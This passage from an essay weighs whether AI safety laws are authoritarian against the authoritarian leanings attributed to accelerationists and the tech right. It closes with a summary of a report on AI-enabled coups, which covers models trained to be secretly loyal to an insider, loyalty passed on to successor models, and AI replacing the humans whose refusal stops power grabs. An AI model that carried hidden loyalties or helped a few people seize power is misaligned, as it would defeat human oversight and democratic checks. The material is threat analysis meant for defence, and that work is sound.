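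Under the state laws, the company decides what counts as an unacceptable risk and what to do about it. That makes these laws the least authoritarian in the table and the least able to stop a company that judges badly. Legislators could strengthen them by publishing minimum standards for the safety frameworks, but then an official would have to judge whether a company's framework was good enough, and critics of licensing fear that kind of discretion.

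The last column is the most awkward for defenders because none of the seven powers has a fixed end, so none is fully narrow by the defenders' own definition. The sponsors of the milder laws could copy the seven-year expiry clause in the Hawley and Blumenthal licensing bill with little downside. An end date would be riskier for the ban or the treaty, since cheats could wait until that date, but those powers would also do the most harm if they outlasted their purpose.

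## The counter-charge against accelerationists and the tech right

Some people reply to the charge of authoritarianism that the loudest critics of AI safety laws are more likely to be authoritarian than the laws' supporters. They mean accelerationists, who want faster AI development and think restraint does more harm than good, and the tech right, meaning technology investors, founders and writers who have sided with the political right. Their evidence includes published doubts about democracy, a manifesto, private cities, surveillance contracts and campaign money, though few of the accused were involved in all of these.

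Most of the writers who make this case are left-wing critics of the technology industry, and some distrust safety advocates just as much. A 2025 op-ed in Common Dreams attacks Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, but also longtermists, who account for much of the concern about existential risk. The argument may therefore also apply to the safety advocates who borrow it.

### From "technocracy" to "fascism"

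*The Despots of Silicon Valley* (LaFrance, 2024), an essay in The Atlantic, made an early version of the counter-charge, calling the industry's ideology "authoritarian technocracy". Adrienne LaFrance, the magazine's executive editor, complained that a few founders and investors impose their systems on people they never consulted. Her best example is OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because he put speed ahead of safety. Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not enforce its decision, which comes close to the ordinary meaning of authoritarian power.

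Some of LaFrance's other evidence is thin. She cites Donald Trump's share of the vote in Silicon Valley, which rose only from 20 per cent in 2016 to 23 per cent in 2020. "Technocracy" is an odd word for rule by investors. She traces the term to engineers in New York who, after the First World War, wanted to replace elected government, whereas Andreessen counts the "credentialed expert worldview" among his enemies.

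Later writers used stronger terms, including "fascism". Klein and Taylor (2025), in *The Rise of End Times Fascism*, described the far right's ideology as a "supremacist survivalism" that bets against the future. Naomi Klein told Democracy Now! that the fascists of the 1930s at least promised a utopia. The journalist Gil Durán summed up the subject of his 2026 book *The Nerd Reich* as "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who believe they are destined to end democracy (Hendrix, 2026, *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*).

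In the book that grew out of their essay, Klein and Astra Taylor write that many scholars of authoritarianism now take the fascist label for granted. Pothast (2026), in *The end times will continue (until morale improves)*, notes that they don't name those scholars. The academic work is more cautious. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Technofascism*, finds "striking resemblances" to historical fascism, and *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* concludes that authoritarian digital capitalism "can turn into" fascist digital capitalism. Neither phrase means that digital capitalism has already become fascist.

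The label also covers two nearly opposite ambitions, since some of the accused want to escape the state and others want to merge their companies with it. Wanting to escape the state conflicts with Mussolini's doctrine that nothing should exist outside it. The charge of betting against the future doesn't fit Andreessen, who looks forward to abundance and a population of 50 billion. Checking what each person said or did is more useful than applying the label.

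### Thiel, Yarvin and the vice president

Thiel's 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, published in a journal of the Cato Institute, is most often quoted for the sentence "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He argued that capitalism is unpopular with voters, and that "capitalist democracy" had become a contradiction in terms because of the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, two groups he said libertarians find hard to win over.

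Taylor, quoted in Durán's *The NYT Catches Up to The Nerd Reich* (2026), summarises the essay as declaring that Thiel would choose capitalism over democracy if he had to pick one. Thiel never wrote that, although it is a reasonable guess at his preference. He proposed leaving for the internet, outer space or settlements on the ocean. After readers objected, he added that no class of people should lose the vote, but that he had little hope that voting would make things better.

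Someone who wants to leave a democracy is less dangerous to it than someone who wants to run it, but Thiel stayed and funded the kind of politics that his essay gave up on. Chait (2016), in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, follows him from the essay to a convention speech for Trump and more than a million dollars in donations. Thiel later gave $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and What to Do About Them*, adds that he has spent millions to oppose a proposed tax on Californian billionaires and to protect the Republican majority in Congress. All of this is legal, and voters could have rejected his candidates.

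Curtis Yarvin, a blogger whose software company Thiel's venture fund backed, wants to replace democracy with a state run like a company, under a chief executive with a dictator's powers. The most serious evidence of his influence is a 2021 podcast interview in which Vance, now vice president, cited him. Vance said that Trump, if he won again, should dismiss every mid-level civil servant and replace them with "our people", and that if the courts tried to stop him, he should dare them to enforce their ruling. This remark matters much more than Thiel's essay, because a politician who proposes to ignore judges threatens the main check on executive power.

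Beyond these men, Durán relies more on association. In Tanguay's summary of *The Nerd Reich*, the ideas pass from a 1997 book about the collapse of the welfare state to Thiel, then through Yarvin to the investor Balaji Srinivasan, with Elon Musk and Andreessen lending them respectability. Durán thinks Yarvin matters because he offers "a window into the souls" of very rich men. But people read and pay many writers whose aims they don't share. Thiel once gave money to MIRI too, and that doesn't show that its researchers want a corporate monarchy. Durán fairly says that he tells much of the story in his subjects' own words. That defence works best for Thiel, who Barrett thinks is the book's main subject.

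### The names in Andreessen's manifesto

The critics' favourite text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, October 2023), which calls for deliberately accelerating technology and ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" for readers to study. One is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian futurist poet who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) traces a passage about struggle and violent assault to the seventh maxim of Marinetti's earlier Futurist Manifesto, with "poetry" changed to "technology". Andreessen says he is paraphrasing an old manifesto but does not name it there. Another saint is Nick Land, the philosopher whose "Dark Enlightenment" essays built on Yarvin's rejection of democracy.

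The other names vary widely in their politics. They include Friedrich Hayek, who wrote *The Road to Serfdom* against both fascism and communism; Bertrand Russell, who wanted a world government to control nuclear weapons; Brad DeLong, an economist who worked in the Clinton administration; Andy Warhol; and the fictional John Galt. Two or three troubling names among 56 suggest poor taste or a wish to provoke more than a political programme.

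The manifesto's text is better evidence than the list. Andreessen names "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism" among his enemies, along with monopolies and cartels, and he wants liberal democracies to be strong. LaFrance accordingly calls the manifesto extremist but "not a fascist document". The extremism is clear where Andreessen treats "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as slogans in a campaign of demoralisation, and where he writes that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder".

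Andreessen's premise that slowing AI down is murder implies that a parliament cannot legitimately vote to slow it down. He does not draw that conclusion or call for force. But his premise has the same weakness that critics see in the fear of extinction, because the stakes are so high that nobody seems entitled to disagree, and a believer in either could convince himself that overriding a vote is justified.

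### Cities run like companies

Reason's *'We Are in a Surprisingly Libertarian Moment'* mentions that Thiel gave money to the Seasteading Institute, which explores ways to build self-governing communities at sea. Common Dreams connects him and Andreessen to Pronomos Capital, a fund that backs new privately governed cities. Klein and Taylor mock one of these cities, Próspera in Honduras, as "a glorified gated community" in a passage that Durán's newsletter, The Nerd Reich, reprinted in *'End Times Fascism'*.

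Próspera is an existing example, set up under a 2013 law that let investors create zones with their own rules. A council of nine governs it, and the founding company names four of the members. Important decisions need six votes, so the company can block them. Residents cannot vote the company out, but they chose to come and can leave.

Other Hondurans have the stronger complaint. Their Congress passed the law after dismissing four judges who had struck down an earlier version. A new Congress repealed it unanimously in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company responded to the repeal by claiming nearly $11 billion from Honduras under a trade agreement, arguing that the state had promised investors decades of stable rules. The prospect of paying that much limits Honduras's power to change its own laws. This is real evidence against the founders of Próspera,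 but much weaker evidence against someone who put money into a fund that invested in it.

Trump and some technology investors want "Freedom Cities" in the United States as well. The Nation (2025) describes plans for futuristic cities, with flying cars, on federal land. Exempting them from federal law would take an act of Congress, which opponents could try to block.

### Surveillance contracts

The same article in The Nation reports that Alex Karp, who founded the data company Palantir with Thiel and others, calls for a union of state and industry to build weapons and surveillance technology, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project. This ambition to merge industry with the state has made more progress than the floating cities. In 2025 the American immigration service gave Palantir a $30 million contract for software to track immigrants, and the army signed an agreement with the company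 worth up to $10 billion over ten years. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) reports that Palantir's public contracts in Europe grew from tens of millions of euros in 2016 to hundreds of millions in 2024. One of the company's recruitment advertisements used the words "we build to dominate", as quoted in AlterNet's *Whispers of the Nerd Reich*.

Palantir answers that it only organises data its customers already hold, but combining that data makes mass surveillance practical. The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against Thiel, who warns that fear of catastrophe could bring a single ruler to power over the whole world, while Palantir, which he co-founded, sells the tools such a ruler would want. The charge does not apply to Jeremy Howard or the Cato Institute, who oppose AI licensing or pauses and do not sell surveillance tools.

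Governments also need no encouragement from accelerationists to monitor their citizens. Barez and colleagues decline to say whether AI is a main cause of the worldwide drift towards authoritarian politics, and their examples come from governments of many kinds. Britain legalised bulk interception in 2016. The Dutch state secretly scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, and members of parliament learned of the system only after leaks. A Dutch court stopped it in 2020, which gave the people affected a remedy, though a slow one.

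### Money against regulation

Musk gave at least $291 million to Trump and other Republicans in 2024, more than any other donor to the party. In September 2026, Barrett wrote that people expected him to spend another $100 million on the midterm elections. Musk's record does not support counting this as money against AI regulation, as critics often do. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and in 2024 he backed the strict California bill that the governor vetoed.

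A clearer case is Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, much of it from Andreessen's firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest in the outcome, used the same method in February 2026 when it gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman's own position is mixed, since he has also joined Altman in calling for limits on AI.

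The New York Review of Books gave a simpler explanation in 2024 for Andreessen's support of Trump. He and his partner Ben Horowitz say they are the world's biggest investors in cryptocurrency, their firm held billions in AI funds, and the Republican platform promised to help both industries. Their motive could be wholly commercial. Oil companies and trade unions also buy influence, which is a good reason to limit campaign spending, but they aren't called fascist for that alone.

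Wealthy opponents of AI regulation have not always won. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Common Dreams called part of a "monarchical dystopian agenda". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted safety laws.

### What the accused reply

Accelerationists answer that they are the ones who want to spread power. Andreessen borrows Hayek's argument that useful knowledge lies with the people closest to a problem, so a central planner can never gather enough of it to decide well. In his view, markets let everyone act on what they know, and a firm that serves its customers badly loses them. He adds that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, a figure from the economist William Nordhaus. He prefers regulating what people do with AI to regulating the technology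 itself, which he says would be "regulating math".

Many of them also support open models, and their case is good because open models limit what a president or a company can take away. If Anthropic's newest models had been open, the June 2026 order could not have taken them away from people who had already downloaded them.

The argument about markets is less convincing. If AI adds $16 trillion a year to the world economy, as one forecast cited by The New York Review of Books suggests, a 2 per cent share would be $320 billion a year for a handful of firms. They would also keep control of the models, whoever got the rest of the money. Open models do not remove that advantage, because a company with a million chips can put roughly a million times as much computing power behind the same model as a person with one graphics card.

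The internet is a discouraging precedent. In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte expected digital networks to dissolve hierarchies. Turner (2019) recalls this prediction in *Machine Politics* and finds it ironic that technologies meant to defeat authoritarians now serve them. The prediction failed partly because a few companies came to own the places where people meet online. An AI model that runs on its user's own machine would avoid that problem, as long as it remained nearly as good as the best models.

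The tech right was also divided over state power in 2026. Palmer Luckey defended the government in its dispute with Anthropic, and Andreessen used the affair to mock safety advocates. But Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's plan for speeding up AI, condemned the Pentagon's treatment of the company, and both the newsletter Out of Control and, eventually, David Sacks criticised the June controls. Whether or not they are right about licensing, these critics opposed coercion when it was aimed at a company whose politics many of them dislike.

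### What "you too" can show

Even if every accusation against Thiel were true, his argument that global controls would produce a global ruler would be no better or worse, just as a doctor's smoking has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. Likewise, the laws that safety advocates want might be good even if Andreessen were right that the advocates were hypocrites in the Pentagon dispute.

One legitimate use of the counter-charge is to reduce the weight given to claims that rest on a speaker's word. If an investor in AI companies predicts that licensing will end in tyranny and gives no reasons, listeners may discount the prediction, as they should when Anthropic says that its own rules would be good for everyone. If he gives reasons, listeners can check them.

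The counter-charge also bears on who will hold power, which is awkward for the people making it. If the vice president's allies would ignore court orders, it would be dangerous to give them a new agency able to block AI models. The worse the tech right is, and the closer it is to government, the stronger the libertarian case against creating the agency. Critics on the left could reply that such people would abuse existing laws anyway, as the events of 2026 suggest, but that is a reason to pass limits on officials, like those Amodei proposes, along with any licensing requirement.

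Whether a licensing agency makes a seizure of power less likely depends on how it changes both the private risk and the government risk. Suppose that over the next twenty years, without new rules, there is a 3 per cent chance that a company or small group uses AI to seize power, and a 2 per cent chance that a government does. A licensing agency halves the private risk to 1.5 per cent. If it raises the government risk to 3 per cent, the total falls from 5 to 4.5 per cent, which is a reason to have the agency. If it raises the government risk to 4 per cent, the total rises to 5.5 per cent. Biographies of billionaires can help to estimate the private risk, but they are little help in estimating how much a particular agency would change the government risk. The calculation also leaves out the catastrophes that the agency is meant to prevent.

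### How AI could help a few people seize power

The best argument that leaving AI alone is also a threat to freedom does not depend on anyone's character. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made it in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Seizing or keeping power illegitimately has always taken the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials.
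2. Those people can refuse, delay or tell others, and this has stopped many attempts.
3. AI able to do their jobs would not have to share their scruples.
4. A leader with enough of that AI could therefore do without them.

Two historical cases support the second step. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and legislators got into the chamber and voted the decree down within hours.

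If a plot needs a thousand people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten people and many obedient machines, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

The Forethought report describes three things that would make a coup easier. A head of state or a company's chief could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him. Someone inside a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and that model might pass on its loyalty to models it helped build. Or a few people could have sole use of AI abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. The plotters might then take over an existing army, build their own force, or dismantle checks from within an elected government.

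The argument has a strong mechanism but underestimates how long it would take. Armies still consist of people, and robots that could replace them in large numbers do not exist. Dismantling checks from within needs much less hardware, because software can already do a good deal of office work. The third step also holds only if developers or governments build systems that obey any order. Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, as good officers do. The Pentagon feared this kind of refusal from Claude, and a model that can refuse unlawful orders can also disobey an elected president acting within the law.

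The argument doesn't favour regulation in general either. Heads of state are among the likely plotters, and a law that gave them early, exclusive access to the strongest models would increase the danger. Some measures that safety advocates have proposed for other reasons would also increase it, such as keeping research secret or merging the leading projects into one. Plan A carries less of this danger because it keeps several companies at the frontier and makes them publish their methods, though two governments would hold the power to switch off the chips.

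The report's remedies are mostly rules that divide power. It says developers should test models for hidden loyalties, and no single person should be able to change what a model is for. Governments should buy from more than one developer and forbid AI systems that answer to an individual official. An accelerationist could accept nearly all of these, since none limits what a model can do or requires a licence. But the testing would need outsiders with access to the companies' training records, and somebody with legal authority would have to send them in.
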